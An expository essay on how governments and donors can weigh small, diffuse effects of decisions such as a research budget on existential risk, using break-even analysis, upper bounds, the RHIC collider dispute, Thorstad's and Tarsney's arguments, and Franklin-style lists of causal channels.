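# Weighing small and indirect effects on existential risk when no detailed model exists

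## The decision, and why ordinary cost-benefit analysis fails on it

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Philosophers and economists who study it mostly look at large, obvious sources, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. But many ordinary decisions may raise or lower it very slightly. A government that funds research or a donor who pays for a clinic slightly changes how fast a society grows, what its people know and which technologies arrive first. Any of these changes could affect humanity's chances of survival, but nobody has a detailed model of such effects.

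The philosopher Nick Bostrom claimed in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, "positive or negative", would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. His reason is the size of the future. If a billion people can live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, at least 10^16 lives are still to come, so even a minute change in the chance of losing them matters a great deal. This argument holds only for people who count future lives roughly as they count present ones, and many do not. For those who do, a cost-benefit analysis that counts only direct effects may leave out most of what is at stake.

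### The basic terms

Bostrom's definition covers extinction and three other permanent outcomes: humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it with good prospects and then ruins them. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that a disaster does not count if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years at about 5%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war over the same period at about 1 in 1,000.

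The definition of existential catastrophe is unsettled. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks, among other things, whether to define it as a loss of potential or a loss of expected value. An event that leaves a very good future possible but far less likely destroys a lot of expected value but perhaps no potential. The choice of definition seldom changes the method for weighing tiny changes in risk, though it can change which events count as existential catastrophes.

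A **direct effect** is a near-term, measurable cost or benefit of an action, such as the money a clinic spends or the number of patients it cures. A **diffuse effect** is a small change in existential risk that an action causes through many long and poorly understood channels. For example, the clinic's patients earn more and their children stay in school longer, and some of the children become engineers who build things that affect the risk. The **sign** of an effect is its direction. A treaty that makes nuclear war less likely lowers existential risk, and a published recipe for a deadly pathogen raises it. **Expected value** is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a $5 ticket with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 has an expected value of $10 − $5 = $5.

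People face **deep uncertainty** when they do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the full list of outcomes. The term comes from policy analysis for water, coastal and climate planning. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* lists three things that may be missing: a model of how the main forces in a system relate, probability distributions for the key variables, and a way to weigh the outcomes against each other. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds the boundaries of the system and which outcomes are of interest. By contrast, a fire insurer with long records can estimate the yearly chance of a house fire at about 1 in 300.

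Climate economics shows that, under deep uncertainty, the recommended policy can depend on how analysts handle probabilities they don't know. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They write that analysts can list such models but generally cannot say how probable each one is. When the team gave all 100 equal probability and maximised expected welfare, the resulting policy reached full decarbonisation nearly thirty years later than a policy chosen to keep the worst shortfall across the same 100 models as small as possible.

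### Cost-benefit analysis in four steps

Governments routinely use cost-benefit analysis to compare policies. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Cost Benefit Analysis* (2023), a guidance note for Australian officials, sets out nine steps, and four of them carry the logic:

1. List the outcomes of each option, compared with a base case: what would happen if current arrangements continued, including any changes that people can reasonably expect.
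2. Assign a probability to each outcome.
3. Value each outcome in a common unit, usually today's money.
4. Multiply each value by its probability and sum.

The expected value of an option *a* is EV(*a*) = Σ p(*o* | *a*) × v(*o*), where *o* runs over the outcomes. Under this rule, the best option is the one with the highest expected value.

The note's example is a rule requiring an industry to install air pollution control equipment. The equipment costs $5 million, plus $1 million a year to maintain, and brings benefits of $3 million a year for four years. At a discount rate of 7% a year, the rule has a net benefit of $1.77 million, and the net benefit is still positive at 3% and 10%. An official can look up or measure every figure, and if the benefits turn out to be only $1 million a year, people will find out by the second year.

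Under the guidance, officials should count all effects on the community and the economy, including indirect ones. They should be cautious about forecasts beyond about 20 years, and when they can't value an effect in dollars, they should explain why it is large or small relative to the others. For a diffuse effect on existential risk, the difficulty lies in giving that explanation.

### The research budget

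Suppose a government is deciding whether to spend $1 billion on extra public research that would produce $5 billion in direct benefits. These figures are invented for illustration. The net direct benefit is $4 billion, so by ordinary cost-benefit analysis the government should spend the money.

The research might also speed up dangerous technology, or speed up protection against it, or both. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a public lecture, gives examples from biology: better modelling can improve the design of vaccines and of pathogens, and faster DNA synthesis helps medical researchers and malicious experimenters alike. The full value of the spending is therefore

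total = $4 billion − (change in existential risk × stake),

where a rise in risk counts as positive and the stake is the value assigned to avoiding an existential catastrophe, in dollars. The government knows the first term. To get the second by the ordinary method, it would have to go through the four steps for a diffuse effect.

### Where the steps fail

The ordinary ways of finding the probabilities for a cost-benefit analysis break down here, though there is good reason to keep the formula. Bostrom treats probability as the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the available evidence, and on that reading there is always some number to put into the formula. But an official who is not an ideally reasonable observer still needs a way to find that number, and Bostrom's definition does not provide one.

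Cost-benefit analysis fails most at assigning probabilities. Suppose, again only for illustration, that the research moves existential risk this century from 10% to 10.0001%. To detect that difference with the usual statistical confidence, an observer would need to compare more than a trillion worlds like ours where the research was funded with as many where it wasn't. We have only one world, and whatever happens in it will be compatible with the research having helped, harmed or done nothing.

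Decision-makers also can't correct their estimates of existential risk by watching what happens, as weather forecasters can. Shulman and Thornley note that no catastrophe has yet killed 5 billion people, their threshold for a global one, so nobody can estimate the risk from past frequencies. And after an existential catastrophe, as the Australian Treasury lecture points out, there is no chance to learn from the failure and try again. A long run of safe years is some evidence about the total risk, but almost none about how much one research budget changed it.

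A more elaborate model does not easily solve the problem. Bostrom, drawing on earlier work by Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, argues that when an analysis yields a very small probability, the chance that the analysis contains a hidden flaw can easily be greater. Suppose a model gives an added risk from the research of 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is badly wrong and the added risk is actually 1 in 10,000, that possibility alone contributes 1 in 10 million, a hundred times the model's own figure. Nearly all of the final estimate then comes from a guess about how the model might be wrong.

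Summing goes wrong too, because the channels interact. The Treasury lecture treats extinction risk as a function of two stocks, dangerous capability *A* and defensive capacity *D*. Risk rises with *A* and falls with *D*. If research increases both, the change in risk is approximately

Δrisk ≈ (∂risk/∂*A*) × Δ*A* + (∂risk/∂*D*) × Δ*D*,

with a positive first term and a negative second one. The sign of the total depends on which is larger. Moreover, neither slope need be constant: easier pathogen design is likely to add less risk in a country with good disease surveillance and fast vaccine production than in one with neither. An analyst who estimates each channel separately, holding everything else as it is today, and then adds up the results can be wrong even if every single estimate was right. *Dynamic Benefit-Cost Analysis for Uncertain Futures* lists such network effects, which may amplify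 or moderate consequences, among the features that defeat standard analysis. The number of them grows quickly. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, observes that each new piece of information brings uncertainty about its relation to every other piece. Ten channels already make 45 pairs.

Cost-benefit analysis also needs a list of outcomes, which nobody can complete. According to the Treasury lecture, no one worried about nuclear weapons, bioterrorism or climate change a century ago. An official in 1926 who carefully listed the long-run dangers of public physics research would have missed the most important one, nuclear weapons. Adding a line for "everything else" does not help much, because an analyst cannot value that line without knowing what it contains, or even whether it is good or bad.

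Valuing works better than the other steps. People disagree strongly about how much future generations count, and the Australian guidance normally counts only people living in Australia, which suits a pollution rule but not an existential risk. But an analyst can write down several values and see what follows from each. Similarly, the standard remedy for uncertain inputs is to run the calculation with both pessimistic and optimistic figures. For the pollution rule, the conclusion was the same at every discount rate. For the research budget, the pessimistic run may show an enormous loss and the optimistic run an enormous gain, which leaves the official no closer to a decision.

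### Targeted effects are different

Not every effect on existential risk raises these difficulties. A targeted effect acts on one known danger through one known channel, so an analyst can often build a usable model of it.

Asteroid surveys are the clearest case in which all four steps of a cost-benefit analysis can be carried out. In a 2003 study, NASA compared the cost of building and running search systems with the benefit of fewer surprise impacts. The benefit came from cataloguing potentially hazardous objects, the ones whose paths come within 7.5 million kilometres of Earth's orbit. NASA used a comparable method in its *2017 Report of the NEO Science Definition Team*. According to the B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report on the Threat*, the update took the probability of impact for asteroids of various sizes, estimated the deaths from different impacts, and compared these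 with the cost of various missions.

Progress in finding asteroids can also be measured. In February 2026 a NASA official said that the agency had located about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids more than 140 metres across (The Washington Times, 2026). Anyone can check next year whether the share has risen. Asteroids of that size threaten cities rather than the species, so such a survey mostly measures ordinary disaster prevention, but the same telescopes and reasoning apply to larger ones. The newspaper also reported that no system is ready to deflect these asteroids, a gap in protection that engineers can describe and cost.

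Cost-benefit analysis is less straightforward for Shulman and Thornley's own proposal, but still workable. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and judge that it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. On their assumptions, this saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, discounted at 7% a year for ten years, the benefit is $646 billion. They make clear that the 0.1 points are a judgement, and concede that experts disagree about what some of the nuclear measures would do. But the measures are meant to reduce these risks, Shulman and Thornley can explain how each is supposed to work, and their argument holds as long as the true reduction is not much below 0.1 points. No such minimum can be set for the research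 budget, because it may increase the risk.

### The order of the steps

An analyst can still reason about the research budget without a full model. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warns that policy methods built on predicting the future can hinder good decisions under these conditions. It is better to start with the break-even change, the change in existential risk that would exactly cancel the $4 billion, than with a prediction. Next, the analyst lists the channels through which the research could raise or lower the risk, and roughly weighs them against one another and against the break-even change. The analyst then judges whether the research raises or lowers the risk overall. This may end in what philosophers call cluelessness, where there are specific reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. The government must still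 choose, even if the estimates range from harmful to beneficial. Finally, it can revise the option so that less depends on the answer, as planners do in robust decision making when they look for plans with acceptable results in many different futures.

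## How large a change in existential risk would reverse the decision

An official can work out the break-even change for the research budget, whose net direct benefit is $4 billion, without predicting anything about its effect on existential risk:

break-even change = net direct effect ÷ stake.

Suppose the stake covers only the 8 billion people now alive, at $1.25 million each. The stake is then $10^16, and the break-even change is $4 billion ÷ $10^16, or 4 in 10 million. The government should still spend the money unless the research raises existential risk by more than that. If the stake also covered future generations and was therefore a thousand times larger, an increase of 4 in 10 billion would cancel the benefit.

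The formula also works for projects that cost more than they directly return, and gives the reduction in risk that would justify the loss. Shulman and Thornley value a reduction of 0.1 percentage points at $646 billion, so their $400 billion package against catastrophes breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. Their best estimate of the reduction is 0.5 points, about eight times as much.

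### Break-even analysis in American regulation

US regulators already use this method for effects they can't quantify. In its Circular A-4 guidance on regulatory analysis, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) asks agencies for a "threshold" or break-even analysis when such effects are likely to be important. The agency works out how small the unquantified benefits could be, or how large the unquantified costs could be, before the rule's net benefit fell to zero.

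In an invented example, a security rule costs $50 million a year, and each attack it might prevent would do $5 billion of damage. Nobody knows how many attacks the rule would stop, but it breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of one by 1 percentage point, and officials can debate whether that is plausible. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a post on the law blog Legal Planet, presents this break-even method as a way for analysts to help with choices that are ultimately value judgements for the President and his appointees.

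OMB issued a revised version of the circular in November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024. The White House's January 2025 executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), required OMB to revoke the revision and reinstate the September 2003 version. OMB did so in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. In February 2026, Cordes (2026), an economist who had reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, still described the revision as rescinded.

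Both versions include break-even analysis, but the 2003 version uses discount rates of 3% and 7% a year, while the 2023 version used 2%. Shulman and Thornley's benefit of $1.27 trillion, ten years away, is worth $646 billion today at 7% and about $1.04 trillion at 2%. An administrative decision about discounting can therefore alter the stake, and with it the break-even change in risk, by more than half.

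Officials know that the security rule either makes attacks less likely or has no effect. The research budget may raise or lower existential risk, so passing a break-even test can only show that any harm is too small to change the decision.

### An upper bound on the effect

To use the break-even change, the official needs a rough estimate of how large the actual effect could be. One way to get this is to assign the programme a share of the total risk in proportion to its spending. Suppose new technology carries an existential risk of 0.1% a year, and the programme's $1 billion is 1/3,000 of the world's annual research spending. The programme's share of the risk is then 0.1% ÷ 3,000, or about 3.3 in 10 million. Both inputs are assumptions, and people who think technology is safer or more dangerous can use their own figures.

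This calculation is generous in one respect, because it ignores everything the research might do to protect people. But it also makes assumptions that could put the bound too low:

- Risk is proportional to spending. A billion dollars spent on redesigning pathogens could easily be a hundred times more dangerous than a billion spent on average research, and a billion spent on archaeology would be far less so.
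- A year of research leads, sooner or later, to one year's worth of risk. If dangers pile up because nobody unlearns how to make a weapon, a year of research may be responsible for more.
- The programme has no special influence on other research. A grant that opens up a new field could matter much more than its budget suggests.

So 3.3 in 10 million is a bound for a typical programme. An official who suspects this programme is not typical should multiply the bound by ten or a hundred.

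The calculation also treats all the risk as new, but much of it may be existing risk that arrives earlier. If the programme speeds up world research by 1/3,000 of a year, every later discovery comes about three hours sooner. Suppose one of those discoveries is a weapon with a 5% chance of ending civilisation, and that somebody would have invented it anyway. Humanity then faces the same 5% chance three hours earlier. The total risk rises only if those three hours matter, for instance because a defence was about to be ready.

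This is less comforting if the stake covers only people now alive, since they care when a catastrophe happens as well as whether it does. If the risk is a steady 0.1% a year, bringing it three hours closer loses them about as many expected years of life as adding 3.3 in 10 million to the risk today. Either way, the loss is the yearly risk, times three hours, times the years they have left. A three-hour shift is negligible for someone concerned with the next million years.

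### The collider dispute

Physicists argued over a real bound of this kind around 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York started its new heavy-ion collider, RHIC. Some people feared the collisions might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Two groups of physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, yet the Moon has survived for 4.5 billion years and stars are not turning into strange matter at any noticeable rate. One group concluded from the evidence of the stars that the chance of catastrophe over ten years of running RHIC was below 2 in 100 million, and called this bound "safe and stringent".

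The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected that a risk of 2 in 100 million is not small when everyone would die. With the 6 billion people then alive, that bound allows for 120 expected deaths, and the other group's most cautious bound, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000. Kent thought it clear that RHIC would never have received political approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. He also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, under which the risk of killing about five people could not exceed 1 in a million a year. Scaled up to the whole population, the same standard requires a risk well below 1 in 10^15 a year.

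Kent stressed that the physicists had found upper bounds on the risk, not estimates of it. Everything they observed is compatible with a risk of zero, and if current theory is right, the risk is zero. He tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the risk was exactly that large. The bound is reassuring enough by itself if they would. Otherwise they need other evidence, such as the theoretical arguments against strangelets, which one of the groups considered sufficient. That group withdrew its reassuring descriptions of the bounds after Kent criticised them.

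Kent's calculation leaves out the benefits of the experiment, which he accepts is a partly fair objection. Besides adding to knowledge, the physics might one day save a great many lives, and the chance of that need not be small compared with 1 in 10^15. If the stake is valued at $10^16, a risk of 2 in 100 million has an expected cost of $200 million, so the collider passes a break-even test if its expected benefits exceed that. A risk of 1 in 100,000 has an expected cost of $100 billion, which is much harder to justify. Kent replies that such a calculation could show that the risk was worth taking, but never that it was negligible, which is what the public had heard.

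### Comparing the bound with the break-even change

If the bound is well below the break-even change, the official can decide on the direct effect alone. If it is well above, the decision depends on the diffuse effect, specifically on whether the research raises or lowers existential risk. If the bound is close to the break-even change, the official has to examine the channels themselves. Because the inputs are so rough, "well below" and "well above" should mean a factor of at least ten.

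For the research budget, the choice of stake alone can produce any of these results:

| What the stake covers | Stake | Break-even change | Bound ÷ break-even change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans only, at Shulman and Thornley's valuation | $6.5 × 10^14 | 6 in 1 million | about 1/19 |
| Everyone now alive, at $1.25 million each | $10^16 | 4 in 10 million | 0.8 |
| A thousand times as much | $10^19 | 4 in 10 billion | about 800 |
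| Bostrom's 10^16 future lives, at $1.25 million each | $1.25 × 10^22 | 3 in 10 trillion | about 1 million |

An official who counts only Americans can fund the research without considering extinction further. Shulman and Thornley's figure is for a catastrophe that kills at least five people in nine, so the stake for extinction would be somewhat higher, but not nearly enough to change the result. An official who counts everyone now alive can't do the same, because 3.3 in 10 million is too close to 4 in 10 million. With either of the larger stakes, the $4 billion hardly affects the decision.

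Under Kent's distinction, a high bound doesn't prove that the effect is large. The research's good and bad effects may partly offset each other, leaving a net change much smaller than 3.3 in 10 million. But with a stake of $10^19, the direct effect would determine the decision only if the net change were less than about 1/800 of the bound. There is no particular reason to expect the increases and decreases in risk to cancel that closely.

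The size of the programme doesn't affect this comparison. A programme ten times larger, with ten times the benefit, has a break-even change and a bound that are both ten times higher. A government can't avoid the problem by splitting its research into small grants and calling each one's effect on existential risk negligible, because each grant's direct benefit is small too.

### The dispute over the stake

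Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives gives the largest stake in the table. He considers it conservative because it assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. With that figure, reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point saves 100 million lives in expectation. If civilisation spreads through space and runs minds on computers, his estimate rises to 10^52 lives.

Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments can't base their policy on the value of future generations' existence. Many citizens don't believe it would be a great loss if future generations never existed. Even for those who do, the argument would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from people today for minuscule reductions in risk. Voters would soon remove a government that took it seriously, since that government might raise taxes on consumption, cut Social Security and medical care, pay researchers large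 salaries not to work on slightly risky technologies, and build colonies permanently sealed off from the rest of the world.

They propose to count what present people would pay to reduce their own risk of death. US agencies estimate this from evidence such as the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs and what they pay for safety. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million per life saved, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million. The $646 billion estimate uses the bottom of that range. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the package is worth $517 billion to them alone, which is still more than its cost. With the main figure, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

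Future generations can still count in this calculation if present citizens care about them. Shulman and Thornley would add whatever people are willing to pay for moral reasons. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on things like refuges, which do little for people today but might let a few survivors rebuild. That willingness can change. In one survey they cite, the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with near-extinction, rose from 23% to 50% when researchers prompted them to consider the long-term consequences.

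This is a good argument about what a government may do with its citizens' money, but a weaker one about how much is at stake, because people who don't exist yet can't pay for anything. A private donor has no voters to answer to, so one who thinks future lives count in full can reasonably use a much larger estimate of what is at stake. A government and a foundation could therefore agree on every fact about a research programme and still reach opposite conclusions.

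In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but argues that fewer of them are at stake than Bostrom calculates. One mistake he finds in Bostrom's calculation concerns cumulative risk, the chance of a catastrophe at any time over a long period. Bostrom's 10^16 lives exist only if humanity survives for a billion years. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to keep the risk below about 2 in a million in every century. Estimates for this century are often 15% to 20%. Reducing cumulative risk over the billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point therefore requires the risk per century to fall by a factor of around 100,000. People today can do very little about the risk beyond the next century or two.

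Another mistake is to ignore background risk. Someone who prevents one catastrophe leaves humanity exposed to all the others. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows how much this matters with a simple model in which every century has the same value *v* and the same risk *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*,

or four centuries' worth if the risk is 20%, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. Suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting the century itself. The *r* cancels, and the gain is *f* × *v*. Even someone who removed all of this century's risk would gain only one extra century in expectation.

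Correcting for both mistakes can change a practical conclusion. Using one of their three models, Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that a $250 billion biosecurity programme would save years of life for $18 to $50 each. With a background risk of 20% per century, Thorstad gets $7,100 to $20,000. If he also assumes that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century, he gets $35,000 to $100,000, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

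Thorstad's point also applies to the research budget. If technology carries a risk of 0.1% a year for ever, humanity can expect to last about a thousand years. At $10^16 per century, the stake is then $10^17 rather than $10^19, and the bound is only about eight times the break-even change. The largest plausible harm stays at about $33 billion however dangerous the official thinks technology is, because doubling the annual risk doubles the bound but halves the stake.

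The main reply is that the risk won't stay this high. On the "time of perils" hypothesis, humanity is passing through a few dangerous centuries, and the risk will become very low if it survives them. Thorstad calculates the value, on this hypothesis, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% per century, the cut is worth 160 centuries. If the risk falls only to 1%, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries. If the danger lasts fifty centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century. So the hypothesis can make the cut very valuable, but only if the danger is brief and the risk afterwards is close to zero.

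Thorstad doubts both conditions. The usual reason for thinking that the risk is high is that technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more destructive. He thinks hopes that humanity will become wiser are too vague to support a fall in risk of several orders of magnitude. He gives more weight to an argument from formal models of economic growth that richer societies will spend more on safety, but he doubts they will spend as much as would be optimal in the model. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI ends the danger by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the risks.

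In Thorstad's model, reducing risk gains less than one might expect even if future centuries are better or more populous than this one. If each century's value grows in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half as much as the present century. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth four and a half times as much as the present century. Population may also shrink. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears in which, if birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, about three times the number now alive.

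However, the time of perils can matter even to someone who is unsure of it. Suppose an official gives a 10% chance to the favourable version, with two dangerous centuries and a risk of 0.01% afterwards. That possibility alone makes the cut worth 16 centuries in expectation, against a tenth of a century if the risk never falls. Thorstad's objections are strong against anyone who treats 10^16 lives as a safe minimum, but much weaker against someone who averages over several possible futures, because the average depends almost entirely on the best ones.

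### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

Many people distrust any argument in which an unlikely but enormous outcome outweighs everything else. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it prefers any chance, however small, of a large enough gain to a certain, moderate one. Maximising expected value is fanatical. Tarsney (2019) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that, given Bostrom's figure of 10^52 possible future lives, this rule would require people to give up large, certain benefits today for a chance of success of around 1 in 10^30. He thinks people can rationally take such a gamble but aren't required to.

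Some defenders of expected value accept the conclusion because the alternatives look worse. Someone who could save a million lives for certain would surely swap this for a 99.9% chance of saving a billion, and then for a slightly lower chance of saving a trillion. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after enough of them the person has only a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of lives. Anyone who rejects that final gamble has to say which swap was wrong.

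Others argue that, over a great many independent choices, someone who maximises expected value will almost certainly do better than someone who doesn't. This is a good reason for an insurer to use expected values, and a reasonable one for a regulator who makes hundreds of road safety rules. It is a poor reason here, because nobody gets to make more choices after an existential catastrophe.

The simplest way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But it matters what the threshold applies to. An official who ignores anything below 1 in a million will ignore the programme's 3.3 in 10 million. If 3,000 officials each do the same for a similar programme, together they ignore a risk of 0.1% a year, which none of them would think negligible.

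Tarsney proposes a rule that doesn't need a threshold. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. For example, one option might save one life for certain, while another has a 1% chance of saving a thousand. Neither dominates when considered alone, because the certain option is more likely to save at least one life and the gamble is more likely to save a thousand. But people who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain about it. If their uncertainty is spread over billions of lives, one extra life might raise the chance of reaching any given total by about 1 in 10 billion. The gamble would raise it by about ten times as much, because it adds ten lives on average. Under suitable conditions, the gamble gives a better chance of reaching every total, so it dominates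 and a rational person has to take it.

The result is different for extreme gambles, because a gamble can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than its own probability of success. If that probability is 1 in 10^30, saving a life for certain raises the chance of reaching ordinary totals by more, however large the gamble's prize, so the gamble doesn't dominate. Either choice is then permissible. Tarsney acknowledges and defends a strange consequence of this rule, which is that what people ought to do can depend on how uncertain they are about things their choice doesn't affect.

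None of these replies gives a government much reason to ignore the research budget if it assumes the smaller stake. A risk of 4 in 10 million is not far below the 1 in a million that British regulators applied to nuclear waste, where only a handful of lives were at stake. The objection is much stronger against a break-even change of 3 in 10 trillion, because the whole case for rejecting $4 billion of benefits would then depend on a very small probability and a very uncertain number of future lives.

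## Listing the ways an action could raise or lower existential risk

An official who counts everyone now alive can't decide on the research budget from the research's direct effect alone, because the largest plausible harm is close to the break-even change. The next step is to list the ways the research could raise or lower existential risk. This is a more careful version of the ordinary list of pros and cons that Benjamin Franklin described in a letter of 1772.

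### Franklin's letter to Priestley

Lord Shelburne, a British politician, offered the chemist and minister Joseph Priestley a post that would require him to leave his congregation in Leeds. Priestley asked Franklin for advice. Franklin replied that he didn't know enough to say what Priestley should decide, but he could explain how to decide. He thought such choices are hard mainly because people don't have all the reasons in mind at once. Different reasons occur to them at different times, so they keep changing their minds.

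Franklin would divide a sheet of paper into two columns, headed Pro and Con, and spend three or four days noting reasons in each as they came to him. Then he struck out reasons of equal weight on opposite sides. If one pro seemed as strong as two cons, he struck out all three. Once he could see which side had reasons left, he waited another day or two in case anything new occurred to him, and then decided. He called this "Moral or Prudential Algebra", though he admitted that nobody can weigh reasons with the precision of real algebra.

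Priestley could tell that a better salary was a pro and moving his family was a con, but with existential risk it is often unclear which column a reason belongs in. "The research will make the country richer" could go in either, since a rich country can afford both disease surveillance and new weapons.

### Writing each entry as a causal sentence

One way round this is to split each entry into two links, joined by an intermediate variable that the action changes and that in turn affects existential risk:

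1. Name an intermediate variable, such as wealth, the speed of technology, international tension or the quality of institutions.
2. State how the action changes it, compared with what would happen otherwise.
3. State how that change affects existential risk.
4. Join the two links in one sentence with a "because".
5. Look for an opposite channel through the same variable, and write that down too.

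For wealth, one channel is "The research makes the country richer, which lowers existential risk because rich countries spend more on safety." The opposite channel is "The research makes the country richer, which raises existential risk because more groups can afford to build dangerous things." Someone who wrote only "economic benefits" under Pro might never notice the second channel.

The size of each effect depends on what would happen otherwise. If private firms would have done half of the research anyway, every entry on both sides shrinks by about half. If the government would otherwise have spent the money on roads, the roads would also have made the country richer.

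Each extra link in a chain makes its overall direction less certain. Suppose an analyst is 80% sure of the direction of each link, and the links are independent. She is right about the direction of a two-link chain if she is right about both links or wrong about both, so the probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. It falls to 61% with three links and 54% with five, which is barely better than chance. It is therefore better to choose variables only one step from the action and one step from the risk.

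In his talk *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) calls such variables signposts. He compares them to the features a chess program uses to score a position, such as material, the mobility of the pieces and the safety of the king. The program can't calculate every line to the end of the game, so it looks some moves ahead and scores the resulting position instead. For a variable to be a good signpost, people must be able to tell whether an action raises or lowers it, and they must have strong reasons to believe that more of it is good or that more of it is bad. "Expected value" fails the first condition because nobody can see what a particular action does to it. "The number of people in this room" meets the first condition but fails the second. The chess comparison is limited because programmers can test whether their scores predict wins by having the program play many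 games, and nobody has a similar record for existential risk.

Bostrom tentatively suggested that more international cooperation and faster progress on controlling AI would be good, and that faster progress in synthetic biology and computer hardware would be bad. He thought faster computers would probably bring powerful AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and would also let people with less understanding build it. He found it very hard to tell whether economic growth raises or lowers existential risk, and people who have modelled it still disagree.

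At this level of detail, it becomes doubtful whether even small good deeds do good overall. Bostrom imagines a secretary in a computer science department who sets up a mailing list to save everyone time. Its main effect on the long-term future might be to speed up the department's AI research slightly, which on his view could make the world worse in expectation.

### Risk factors and security factors

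The second link, from the intermediate variable to existential risk, is usually harder to judge. The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *existential risk factor* defines an existential risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor as anything that decreases it. Both terms come from Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). A risk factor may work entirely by making other dangers worse, without being able to destroy humanity directly as an asteroid could.

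Ord estimates the effect of a risk factor by imagining the world without it. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he puts total existential risk over the next century at about 1 in 6. He guesses that this would fall by about a tenth, or 1.7 percentage points, if war between great powers were impossible, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. The risk from asteroids is far below 1%, so on Ord's figures, working to keep the peace between America and China may address a larger part of existential risk than tracking asteroids. Ord also guesses that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1% and 1%, mainly by straining relations between countries and using up their capacity to solve other problems.

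An official can use a figure like this to estimate the size of an indirect effect. Suppose the research budget alarmed a rival power, making a great-power war more likely by one part in 100,000. If existential risk rises in proportion to the chance of war, it would increase by 1/60 × 1/100,000, or about 1.7 in 10 million. That is a little under half the break-even change of 4 in 10 million. The calculation depends on Ord's guess, which he supports with reasons but doesn't derive from data.

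The contributions of different factors don't necessarily add up to the total risk, because factors overlap. Ending great-power war would also prevent some of the harm from weak international institutions, so improving those institutions afterwards would reduce risk less than it would today.

A factor's effect can also change direction as conditions change. More wealth might lower existential risk in a poor world that can't afford vaccines, but raise it in a rich one where thousands of private laboratories can edit a virus. The second link should therefore describe the effect of a small change from present conditions, not whether wealth is good in general.

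Ord is sceptical of scenarios that require two disasters to coincide. If each has a 1 in 100 chance and they are independent, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. Such a scenario is worth listing mainly when one disaster makes the other much more likely.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Research can speed up both dangerous and protective technology, so its effect on existential risk depends largely on which comes first. Bostrom defends differential technological development, the principle of slowing down technologies that raise existential risk and speeding up those that lower it.

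The principle is based on a conjecture that people will eventually develop every useful general technology that is possible, unless civilisation collapses. If so, declining to fund a dangerous technology cannot prevent it for ever, but people can still influence what already exists when it arrives.

Suppose somebody will invent a new weapon in 2050 and a defence against it will follow in 2060. In the ten years between, the weapon carries an existential risk of 0.1% a year, or about 1% in total. A programme that brings every technology forward by one year moves the two dates to 2049 and 2059, which leaves the gap at ten years and the risk at 1%. If the programme brings forward only the defence, the gap falls to nine years and the risk to 0.9%. If it brings forward only the weapon, the risk rises to 1.1%.

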